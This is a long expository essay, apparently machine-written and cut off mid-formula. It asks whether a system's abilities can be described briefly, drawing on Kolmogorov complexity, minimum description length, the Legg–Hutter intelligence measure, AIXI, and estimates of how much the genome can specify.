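# Can a system's ability to achieve goals be summarised by a few core skills? Descriptive simplicity and descriptive complexity

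## The question, the two answers and the basic notions

People disagree about whether a short description can capture how well a system, such as a person, an animal or a machine, achieves its goals. On one view, a few general abilities account for most of its successes and failures, so anyone who knows how well the system learns, reasons and plans can roughly predict how it will do at chess, cookery or tax law. On the rival view, the system's ability in each of these areas has to be described separately, because success at one is little help in predicting success at the others.

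Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recounts how the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarised some seventy definitions of intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition leaves open whether that ability is one thing, several or thousands.

A *goal* is an outcome together with a test of whether the system has brought it about, such as checkmating a given opponent within an hour. A *domain* is a group of goals that call for similar knowledge or methods, as chess openings and chess endgames do. Domains have no natural borders ("board games", "chess" and "rook endings" could each be one), so anyone who uses the word has to state the grouping. A *capability profile* lists how well one system does at each goal in a stated set. Each entry may be a yes or no, or a rate, such as winning seven games in ten.

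### Three profiles

This example uses six goals and three systems: a chess program, a nurse in Lisbon who plays a little chess, and an imagined machine whose successes follow no pattern.

| Goal | Chess program | Nurse | Scatter machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a club player at chess | yes | no | no |
| Solve a chess endgame puzzle | yes | sometimes | yes |
| Dress a wound | no | yes | no |
| Translate a letter from Portuguese into English | no | yes | yes |
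| Boil an egg | no | yes | no |
| Multiply two twelve-digit numbers in a minute | no | no | yes |

Now suppose someone asks about a seventh goal, giving an injection. How much does a listener need to hear about each system to predict the result?

A narrow system can be very easy to describe. One sentence is enough for the chess program: it wins at chess and does nothing else. Real programs have come close to this. *General intelligence*, an encyclopaedia-style article on the concept, gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo planned over legal Go moves and could learn no other domain, so it could not have improved its chances by phoning Lee at night to disrupt his sleep.

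The nurse takes longer to describe. From her languages, training and hobbies, a listener can predict the six entries and many others, including the injection, but will make some mistakes, such as not expecting her to be a good carpenter. These predictions rely on regularities among people. One, which the psychologist Kyllonen describes, is that scores on any two cognitive tests correlate positively. Chollet observes that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it at a high level must have an ability to learn that could have gone into other skills. We can't infer this about a program from the same entry in its profile.

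For each goal, a coin toss decides the entry in the scatter machine's column. The machine solves endgame puzzles and loses to club players, and neither result helps predict whether it will succeed at the injection. Even hearing a thousand entries doesn't help a listener predict the next one. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) illustrates this kind of list with the Manhattan phone book, in which no simple edit to the first half produces the numbers in the second half. Nobody has built such a machine, but it represents the extreme case, a profile with no pattern to summarise.

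### The two answers

A *core skill* is an ability that appears in the short description and helps determine performance on many goals. People who expect a few core skills to suffice think that domains that look different involve much of the same work. A ship's captain and a smith both fit small tactics into longer plans and correct their movements as they go, though *General intelligence* suggests that their work would seem quite unrelated to an ancient Greek. If most goals break down into the same few subproblems, skill at those subproblems determines most of the profile. People who hold this view accept that the nurse had to learn English before she could translate into it, but they count such gaps in knowledge as exceptions, which they expect to be few or easy to state.

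The other answer is that success depends mostly on knowledge and methods that do not carry over from one domain to another, so describing a system that is strong in twenty domains takes about twenty entries. Some skills may well be useful in more than one domain, but on this view the exceptions to any general rule soon lengthen the description by more than the rule shortens it.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human ability is specialised. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen. Many regard him as the greatest chess player in history, but he cannot compete with the best programs. They argue that people think of him as good at chess only because other people are so bad at it. In their view, evolution fitted humans for the tasks that mattered to survival, and humans feel general because they cannot perceive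 their own blind spots. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in December 2025. Hassabis argues that a brain, like a universal computer, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

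Much of that exchange concerns breadth, which differs from length of description. "Good at whatever helped our ancestors survive, poor at the rest" would be a very short description of a specialised creature, provided that it sorted the goals correctly. A system with enormous breadth might still need a separate entry for each domain. The Carlsen example does show that a profile needs a stated standard of success, since his entry for chess changes completely when he is compared with computers instead of other people.

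*General intelligence* sketches two caricatures: a sceptic who doubts that skill at driving blue cars has much to do with skill at driving red ones, and a believer who thinks that no program could play noughts and crosses without an algorithm general enough for everything humans do. Almost everyone's view lies between these extremes, and people disagree about how many core skills there are and how many exceptions remain.

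*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides an example from the middle of the range. It rates tasks on eighteen scales of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and rates language models on the same scales. In its simplified illustration with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts failure because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the system has only 2. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain account of the same study, reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive that is depends on how often the models succeed, since a listener who always guesses "yes" will usually be right about a strong model. Still, the ratings are a fairly short description of a system, and they yield predictions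 about goals that the description doesn't mention.

### Measuring a description

The natural unit of length is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed code, including the bits for exceptions. If a profile records a yes or no for each of 1,024 goals, writing it out in full takes 1,024 bits. Now suppose a 100-bit rule gets all but twenty entries right. Identifying one goal among 1,024 takes ten bits, so listing the twenty exceptions takes 200 bits and the whole description takes about 300. With ninety-three exceptions, the description would be longer than the full list, although a more efficient code could handle more exceptions before that happened.

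A different code would give different numbers. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently removed most of this freedom by allowing any description that a computer can execute. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, compares a string of a million ones with a random string. A program that prints a million ones needs only an instruction to repeat "1" and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. A random string, such as the record of a million coin tosses, almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

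The "almost certainly" follows from counting programs. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so there are too few to print every string of m bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, derive from this that fewer than 1 in 2^k of these strings have a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. When k is 20, that is less than one record of tosses in a million. The binary digits of π also look like coin tosses, but a short program can print any number of them. A profile that looks like scatter might likewise follow a rule that nobody has spotted.

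*Conditional complexity*, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If x is a record of a million coin tosses, the program needs only an instruction to reverse its input when y is the same record backwards, but nearly a million bits when y is an unrelated record. For capability profiles, y has to include the list of goals, since nobody can predict a result without knowing the goal. Zhou and colleagues' method also needs each task's ratings on the eighteen scales.

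The answer can depend on what else the description may take as given. "Trained as a nurse" is a short phrase for a listener who knows what nurses do, but someone who knew nothing of human life would need volumes in its place. Goldfeder and colleagues object that people define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the model of it. In this notation, their worry is that a person's profile may be short given a y that includes knowledge of people, and much longer without it.

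K depends on the chosen universal computer, but only up to a constant. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, compares the programming languages LISP and Python. For any string, the lengths of its shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a Python program can include a LISP interpreter, whose length does not depend on the string. The constant may be large. It is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but it could exceed the length of a profile of sixty goals, and a language designed for the purpose could print one favoured profile on a one-bit command. The claim that a real system's profile has a short description therefore requires either a long list of goals or a code that someone fixed before seeing the results.

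No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a search program could go through all strings in order, calculate K for each, and print the first whose K exceeds a million bits. The search program would consist of a fixed set of instructions plus the number one million, which takes few bits to write down, so its total length would be far below a million bits. (If the instructions were unexpectedly long, a higher threshold would work.) Yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. It is still possible to find upper bounds on K, and an ordinary file compressor such as gzip produces one every time it runs. Finding a short description of a profile therefore shows that one exists, but a search that finds none may have missed it.

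### Names for the dispute

*Descriptive simplicity* means that a capability profile follows, with few exceptions, from a description much shorter than the list itself. *Descriptive complexity* means that no description of the profile is much shorter than specifying each domain separately. The chess program falls under descriptive simplicity and the scatter machine, almost certainly, under descriptive complexity. The disagreement is about systems like the nurse. Neither phrase is an established term in this sense. Logicians use "descriptive complexity" for the study of how rich a language must be to express a computational problem, and some authors use it as another name for K. There is no agreed threshold for "much shorter", so two people could accept the same figures and still choose different labels.

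Related disputes go by other names. Salamon and colleagues use "intelligibility of intelligence" to mean the extent to which an efficient and generally intelligent program could be derived from a few simple principles, like those of physics. Other writers contrast "compact" general intelligence, a single method that works across domains, with an "ensemble" of many narrow methods. Both ideas concern how a system works inside, which can't always be inferred from its profile. Chollet describes an older dispute over whether the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs, a view he associates with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, or a blank slate that can learn anything. He thinks both views are probably wrong.

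Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish realism, which takes intelligence to be a single universal capacity, from pluralism, which takes it to be many capacities tied to their contexts. They treat the two as ends of a continuum. A researcher who scores each domain separately but still publishes an overall ranking falls in between. A strict pluralist would object to the table of six goals even before any descriptions were measured. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. On the pluralist view, an ant and a human walking home are solving different problems, so the table row that compares them is the analyst's invention.

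## How long a description of a system's abilities has to be

Once both sides accept a list of goals, they can settle much of the dispute by counting bits. The usual method comes from the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 for choosing between explanations of data. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives its simplest form, which is to choose the hypothesis H with the smallest total L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has the hypothesis. A message with these two parts is called a *two-part code*.

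Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain the idea with a sender and a receiver who have the same table, except that the receiver's copy lacks the last column. The table describes fourteen Saturday mornings by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and the last column records whether each morning suited some activity. Sending that column entry by entry takes 14 bits. If the weather mostly determines the entries, the sender can save bits by stating a rule about the weather and then listing the mornings that break it.

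In a capability profile, each row is a goal, the shared columns contain what both people know about the goals, and the missing column contains the system's results. The first part of the message describes the system's general abilities, and the second part lists the exceptions. The profile is descriptively simple if the whole message is much shorter than a plain list of the results.

Quinlan and Rivest code the exceptions by sending their number, k, and then specifying which k rows they are. This takes few bits when k is small, but otherwise it can take more than using one bit per row. Nine of the fourteen mornings suited the activity, and coding them this way without any rule takes 14.9 bits instead of 14.

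A long two-part message doesn't show that K(profile | goals) is large, since a better code may exist. Universal codes are designed to do well on many kinds of pattern, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that two-part codes are generally not the shortest of them. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some two-part codes are never longer than a rival two-part code by more than a constant, whatever the data.

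### A thousand goals

Suppose a system passes or fails each of 1,000 goals, so a plain list of the results takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that the sender and receiver share a *difficulty ranking*, an ordering of the goals from easy to hard that is meant to hold for many systems.

| Pattern in the results | Contents of the message | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the ranking | where passes give way to failures | 10 |
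| One threshold, 50 exceptions | the threshold (10), the number of exceptions (10), which goals they are (282) | 302 |
| Ten domains of 100 goals, each with its own threshold | ten thresholds | 67 |
| Random scatter | every result | about 1,000 |

A threshold can fall in 1,001 places, counting "passes nothing" and "passes everything", so specifying one takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. The table has 282 bits for fifty exceptions, rather than the 500 needed to name them one at a time at ten bits each, because their order doesn't matter and the sender only has to pick one set of fifty. With 200 exceptions, the rule is still correct for 80% of the goals, but the message takes 737 bits, which is only about a quarter shorter than the full list.

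In the row with ten domains, each threshold has 101 possible positions, so stating it takes 6.7 bits. All ten take 67 bits, far fewer than the 1,000 for the plain list, but a profile with one entry for each domain is what someone who believes in separate abilities would expect. Showing that a few core skills suffice therefore requires a description shorter than 67 bits, not just one shorter than the plain list. This could be possible if, for example, the ten thresholds all lie close to one general level. Stating that level takes 6.7 bits, and choosing one of five small adjustments for each domain takes another 23, for a total of about 30.

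The system with one threshold and fifty exceptions has only one underlying ability, but its description is longer than that of the system with ten unrelated thresholds, because scattered exceptions can take more bits to describe than whole domains do. The description also gets longer as the goals are divided into more domains. A hundred domains of ten goals would take 346 bits, and a thousand domains of one goal each would be the same as the plain list.

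### The price of the ranking

Every figure that uses a threshold applies only if the receiver already has the ranking. There are 1,000! ways to order 1,000 goals (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), so sending an arbitrary ranking takes log₂ 1,000!, or about 8,529 bits. For one system, the ranking and the threshold together are more than eight times as long as the list they replace. Once the receiver has the ranking, the threshold saves 990 bits per system, so this code is shorter overall than separate lists only if it describes at least nine systems. If every system also has fifty exceptions, it must describe at least thirteen. Dividing the goals into ten domains takes no fewer bits than a single ranking if the sender has to say which goals belong to each domain and in what order, because that is another way of arranging 1,000 goals.

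Two profiles can be encoded in fewer bits if one system passes every goal that the weaker one passes. Each goal then belongs to one of three bands (both pass, only the stronger passes, neither passes), and the two profiles together take about 1,586 bits instead of 2,000. A single system has only two bands, so its profile can't be shortened this way. Any single profile fits a threshold if the goals are ranked with its passes first and its failures last, but that ranking only restates the profile. A ranking is informative only if it is based on something other than the results it is supposed to explain.

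Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, describe two ways to determine a goal's difficulty. One uses the results of other systems, counting a goal as easy if most of them achieve it. The other uses the goal's own properties, which can be its size, its number of components, or the working memory it requires.

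Zhou and colleagues take the second route. They wrote a rubric for each of their eighteen scales, with levels running from 0 to 5 or more, and had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 test questions. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. These levels don't depend on which systems take the test. The receiver does need the rubrics and a language model that can apply them, which is a lot to assume for one profile. But this requirement doesn't grow with the number of systems and questions the rubrics cover.

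*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proposes a more abstract measure, which counts an environment as easy if many simple policies (rules for choosing actions) do well in it. By this measure, a complex environment can be easy. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing succeeds. Hernández-Orallo worked out his measure on tiny artificial worlds made of rows of cells that change by fixed rules. Applying it to cookery or tax law would be far harder.

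Descriptive simplicity therefore concerns K(profile | goals), and how much the profiles of many systems share once the goals are given. Both are about the length of the record, whereas Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must themselves be complex is about the length of the program that produces the record.

### How much error to allow

The messages so far reproduce every result. If the receiver accepts fifty errors, the sender can describe the profile with fifty exceptions in 10 bits instead of 302 by leaving the exceptions out.

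Allowing errors also shortens the description of a random profile. A description that may be wrong about 50 of the 1,000 goals covers roughly 2^282 profiles. There are 2^1,000 profiles in all, so covering them takes about 2^718 descriptions, and a typical random profile needs about 718 bits. Allowing 250 errors reduces this to about 193 bits, and allowing 500 reduces it to one bit, because either "passes everything" or "fails everything" is right for at least half the goals. Any profile has a short description if enough errors are allowed, so the claim "ten bits describe this system" can be checked only if it includes an error rate, such as 5%.

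Plotting the remaining uncertainty against the number of bits used gives more information than any single tolerance. Kolmogorov's *structure function*, which Grünwald and Vitányi discuss, is a general version of this plot. For each limit on program length, it gives the number of bits needed to pick the profile out of the smallest set that contains it and that a program within the limit can specify. In the example, 20 bits for the threshold and the number of exceptions narrow the possibilities to a set of 2^282 profiles. The function never rises as the limit increases, and it reaches zero when the limit is high enough to specify the profile exactly.

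*Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* proves that curves of error against description length can have many different shapes for different individual strings. If a few core skills account for most of a profile of abilities, the error should drop steeply within the first few dozen bits and then fall slowly as further bits describe the exceptions. If the abilities are scattered without a pattern, there is no early drop.

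Counting errors is also a crude way to treat a system that succeeds seven times in ten. A finer method has the rule give each goal a probability of success, p, and charges −log₂ p bits for each success. When the rule gives a 90% chance, a success takes 0.15 bits and a failure takes 3.3. Hernández-Orallo describes a standard formula for such probabilities, from the branch of psychology that designs tests:

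p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the goal, a sets how steeply success rises with ability, and c is the chance of succeeding by guessing. When a is very large and c is zero, the formula becomes the sharp threshold in the example.

### Ways to rig the answer

Whoever chooses the goals can make the same system's abilities look simple or complex. Suppose a system always wins at chess, and its success at any other goal is as random as a coin toss. If the list has 900 chess goals, one for each of 900 club players, and 100 other goals, the system's profile takes little more than 100 bits to describe and looks simple. The profile takes about 990 bits and looks complex if only ten of the 1,000 goals are chess goals.

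Splitting or bundling goals has similar effects. Zhou and colleagues describe an exercise of ten easy additions that succeeds only if all ten are right. The exercise is harder than a single addition, even though it requires no harder arithmetic. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time, independently, completes the exercise only about 60% of the time. If the additions are treated as ten separate goals, the system achieves each of them 95% of the time.

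Regrouping the same results can reverse a judgement about which agent is more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine two agents that take six tasks of four items each and have the same average score, 0.625. When the results are grouped by task, the first agent looks more general, because it scores above zero on all six tasks while the second fails two completely. But if the same 24 items are sorted into four domains, the first agent fails every item in one of them.

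No list of goals is neutral. The best available safeguards are to fix the list before seeing any results, to explain how the goals were chosen, and to test the description on goals that were not used to write it.

The choice of code also needs limits, because a code can make a favoured profile look simple by giving it a one-bit command. A dictionary can hide complexity less obviously. If it lists 1,000 ready-made profiles under names such as "nurse" and "chess program", picking one takes only ten bits, but writing the dictionary takes a million bits if the profiles have no pattern, and those bits should be counted too. Similarly, a researcher who tries 1,000 rankings and reports the best should add ten bits to identify which one it was. The extra ten bits hardly matter if the ranking saves 700 bits, but they cancel a saving of eight.

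Grünwald advises restricting the code so that anyone can compute the shortest message in it. For instance, a code might allow only thresholds and exceptions. A restricted code will miss some real patterns, so a researcher who finds no short description should report only that none exists in that code.

Some profiles have short descriptions for trivial reasons. A brick fails all 1,000 goals, so "fails everything" describes its profile perfectly. It meets the definition of descriptive simplicity, but it has no core skills, because no ability helps determine its results. The profile of an infallible system has an equally short description.

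Milder versions of the same problem are common. If a system passes 900 goals and its failures follow no pattern, stating the number of passes and then identifying the failures takes about 474 bits. That is less than half the length of the full list, even though the description uses no rule about which goals are hard. A fairer baseline is therefore the length of the message needed by someone who knows only how many goals the system passes. On that baseline, a brick leaves nothing to explain. If the 900 passes are instead the 900 easiest goals on a shared ranking, the ranking shortens the message from 474 bits to 10, because the message only has to state a threshold.

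Microsoft reports that Zhou and colleagues' method is 88% accurate. At that rate, it would make 120 errors on 1,000 goals, and identifying which predictions were wrong would take about 525 bits. Giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions could reduce the number of bits needed.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned their phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a formula that gives each agent a single number:

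Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they favour simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple hypotheses. In this formula K applies only to environments, so it doesn't measure the length of the agent's profile.

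The measure ranks some agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at championship level, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that tries actions and keeps a table of which ones earned reward scores higher, since it earns some reward in many environments. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because K isn't computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition, unsuited to evaluating real agents directly.

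The choice of universal computer matters more here than it does for K. A change that lengthens one environment's program by twenty bits divides its weight by about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can be given a score as close to the maximum as one likes by choosing a suitable universal computer. Their construction gives a large weight to an environment that stops all reward as soon as an agent departs from the chosen agent's behaviour. They regard such computers as unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple reference computers to matter little for highly intelligent machines.

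Even with the computer fixed, the score gives little information about the profile. In the example with 1,000 goals, suppose the listener learns that a system passed exactly 500. Almost 2^995 profiles fit that score, so the listener still needs about 995 bits to recover the right one. Real averages have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues remark that nobody can tell from DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy.

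Different profiles with equal Legg–Hutter scores are easy to construct using a result from *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023). The paper shows how to define an agent that performs as if it had picked one of several other agents at random at the start and then acted as that agent throughout. Its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of picking each one. If two agents have the same score but one does well only where the other does badly, every mixture of the two also has that score, and each choice of probabilities gives a different profile.

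Under weak conditions, any measure that averages performance across environments provably equals performance in a single environment, up to a constant factor, so a score designed to reward breadth has the same mathematical form as a score on one test.

The weights also hide differences between agents. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Two agents could perform equally well in the simpler environments, differ in nearly all the rest, and still get almost the same score.

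An average score narrows down the individual results most when it is close to 0% or 100%. If a system passed 990 of 1,000 goals, about 78 more bits are enough to identify the 10 it failed. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replace the average with two numbers, capability and generality, which depend on a measure of difficulty. Social scientists call it a Guttman scale when every system passes all goals up to some point in the same difficulty ranking and fails all the harder ones. Anyone who has the ranking can then recover all 1,000 results from the number of passes.

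## Simple performance, simple mechanism and simple learning rule

A capability profile records a system's results. The profile, the mechanism that produces those results, and the rule by which the system acquired the mechanism each have their own description length. Any of the three can be short while another is long.

A machine could give the telephone number of any of a million subscribers by looking up the name in a table. If the seven-digit numbers follow no pattern, each takes about 23 bits, and no program that does the same job can be much shorter than 23 million bits. But the machine's profile fits in one sentence: it answers every question about a subscriber's number and fails at everything else. The sentence can leave out the numbers because each goal on the list comes with a test of success.

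A large mechanism can still be simple. A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers below 10,000 has 100 million entries and fills about 2.7 billion bits, but a few lines of code can regenerate it.

A short program, on the other hand, can have erratic results. Suppose a program takes a true-or-false exam of 1,000 questions and answers each one according to the next binary digit of π. It gets about half of them right, and neither the subject nor the difficulty of a question helps predict which. A threshold on a difficulty ranking won't shorten this profile. Its Kolmogorov complexity is low all the same, because anyone with the questions and the correct answers can run the program and mark its work. In general,

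K(profile | goals) ≤ K(mechanism) + a constant,

as long as the mechanism leaves nothing to chance and the list of goals contains enough detail to simulate every test. (For dressing a wound, it would have to contain a simulated patient.) A short mechanism therefore guarantees a short description of the profile, but perhaps only one that amounts to running the mechanism. People who expect a few core skills to suffice are claiming more than that, since they think that levels of ability and difficulty predict the results. The inequality also works in only one direction, as the telephone machine shows.

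Chollet describes how researchers wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as people to play chess. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that people were known to use, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through sequences of moves, a method that carried over only to similar board games.

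Mechanisms of different complexity can also perform equally well. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compares directly trained networks with networks in which a second, smaller network generates the connections between modules. The generated networks did as well on the tasks as the directly trained ones and were far more compressible. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a regular profile can come from many small components rather than a single central ability.

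The learning rule can be much shorter than what it produces. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. What the network has learned is far harder to describe and may have no compact description. The paper conjectures that the brain's rules for development and learning are also much easier to understand than their results.

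### Compact and ensemble intelligence

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is about mechanisms. It defines an optimiser as a process that finds ways to achieve a goal, and general intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. The definition includes efficiency because blind search would eventually solve any finite problem. Under the post's *compact general intelligence hypothesis*, a single process can optimise efficiently across the domains that come up in the real world. Under its *ensemble general intelligence hypothesis*, no single process is both efficient and universal enough, so a general system has to combine many narrow optimisers and select or generate the right ones for each problem.

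The post's author thinks the human brain looks more like an ensemble. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and in a very rare condition the reverse happens. This is good evidence of separate machinery, but it doesn't show whether healthy people who are good with faces tend to be good with objects too. A listener would need to know this to predict one result from the other.

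The author mostly uses "compact" to mean "non-composite", which is different from having a short description. A thousand narrow optimisers have a short joint description if one brief rule generates them all. A single network with patternless weights could count as non-composite and still take billions of bits to describe.

The clearest example of the difference is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in a single formula. At step k it takes the action

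a_k = arg max over a_k of Σ_(x_k) … max over a_m of Σ_(x_m) (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each x is an observation together with a reward r, and m is the last step. The final sum covers every program q that outputs the whole sequence of observations and rewards when given the agent's actions. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), much as in the Legg–Hutter measure. AIXI uses these weights to predict the results of each course of action. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to step m, assuming that it will keep choosing well.

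This is a very short definition of a very general agent, but no program can carry it out exactly, so the inequality above doesn't apply to it. Versions that limit the length and running time of candidate programs can be short and computable, but they are too slow to be practical. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, another essay from the same forum, treats AIXI as one formal version of a universal learner and calls it "dumb as a rock" in practice.

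The 2022 post says that AIXI and its approximations are not compact, "even if their Kolmogorov complexity might appear to be low". It gives no argument for this, but the reason is presumably that AIXI's predictions come from an enormous collection of separate programs, each a different model of the world, and only the rule for combining them is short. But AIXI applies the same rule in every domain, so one could equally call it a single process. Whether a system is composite depends on how one divides it into parts, and the post offers no measure for that comparable to counting bits.

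One commenter objected that there are three classes of intelligent agent, not two. A "simple" agent applies one process to every task without adapting internally. An "ensemble specialized" agent has special processes for particular kinds of task and can do little else. A "universally adaptable" agent also needs special processes, but it can build new ones for new tasks. The commenter thought humans are partly adaptable and partly specialised. The post's author replied that they had mostly meant "ensemble" to cover the adaptable kind.

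The commenter added that even a simple agent needs separate knowledge for each domain. However it gets good at chess, part of what it learns will be about particular arrangements of chess pieces, which won't help it at Go. A non-composite mechanism can therefore have a profile that needs an entry for each game it has studied. The author answered that improving an adaptable agent's building process would mostly help it learn new domains faster, not make it more accurate in those it already knows. If so, the improvement wouldn't show in the agent's profile until it had learned something new.

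### How much the genome can specify

If people are adaptable agents, the genome limits how long the inherited part of the building process can be. Michael Nielsen estimates this limit in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs. Each base pair is one of four letters, so it takes two bits to specify, and the whole difference takes 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain, so Nielsen assumes half "for the sake of argument", or 125 million bits. That is as much information as about 25 million words of English. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and describing each with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits, more than half a billion times Nielsen's estimate for the genetic difference that affects the brain.

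The first figure, 125 million differences, is probably an undercount, because comparisons between species have traditionally left out the most repetitive and fast-changing regions, as Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) note in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. The figure also leaves out everything that humans share with chimpanzees. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles lie in the difference, but he concedes that the key to intelligence may be mostly shared. His conclusion holds even if we count the whole human genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits. The wiring estimate is still about 12 million times as long.

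Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, similarly estimate that listing the connections in the cortex alone would take at least 100,000 times as much information as the human genome holds. The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons. A full list of their connections would take at most about 90,000 bits, or a few times that with the connection strengths, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. The worm's genome could therefore specify every connection, while the human genome has to encode rules for forming them, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours".

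The genome therefore limits the combined length of the inherited learning rule and any inherited skills. It does not determine performance, since identical twins raised in Lisbon and Osaka have nearly the same genome but would pass different language tests.

We also can't infer how complex a person's performance is from the figure for the wiring. Experience would have to add about 74 million bits every second for thirty years to supply 70 quadrillion bits. Most of the detail in the wiring seems more likely to follow from simpler rules or to be random, so a description of what a person can do could leave out much of it.

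An experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues suggests that we can't infer from the genome's small size that it encodes a general learner rather than many separate skills. They trained a network with about 600,000 connection strengths to read handwritten digits. They also trained a much smaller network, with about 2,000 parameters, to act as its genome. The small network receives labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. A digit reader built entirely from these outputs got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network.

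The small network had encoded one particular skill. When the researchers used it to set up a network for recognising clothes, that network learned slightly more slowly than one starting from random connections. The results were better with colour photographs, where passing on the first two layers in compressed form helped a network learn to read house numbers more than passing on the uncompressed layers did.

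At 32 bits per parameter, the digit reader's "genome" takes about 64,000 bits, so Nielsen's 125 million bits could hold nearly 2,000 skills of that size. Real skills may need far more or far less. Still, the size of the genome alone is not evidence for a few core skills over a large inherited collection.

Nielsen recounts an experiment on newborn ferrets that gives more direct evidence for a shared learning rule. In 2000, a team led by Mriganka Sur reported that it had rerouted signals from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a map of visual directions, messier than the usual one but clearly similar, and the ferrets learned to respond to lights. Nielsen calls this limited evidence, since the tests covered only crude aspects of vision. He favours a simple explanation of intelligence over Minsky's many different processes, but doubts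 that anyone will find a program of a thousand lines or fewer that implements AI.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a stated range of tasks. By this definition, a chess program has skill, but the intelligence belongs to the programmers who wrote it and could have written something else. He compares such a program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

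Leaving out a weight for how much each task matters, a learner that reliably reaches the required skill at a task scores

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

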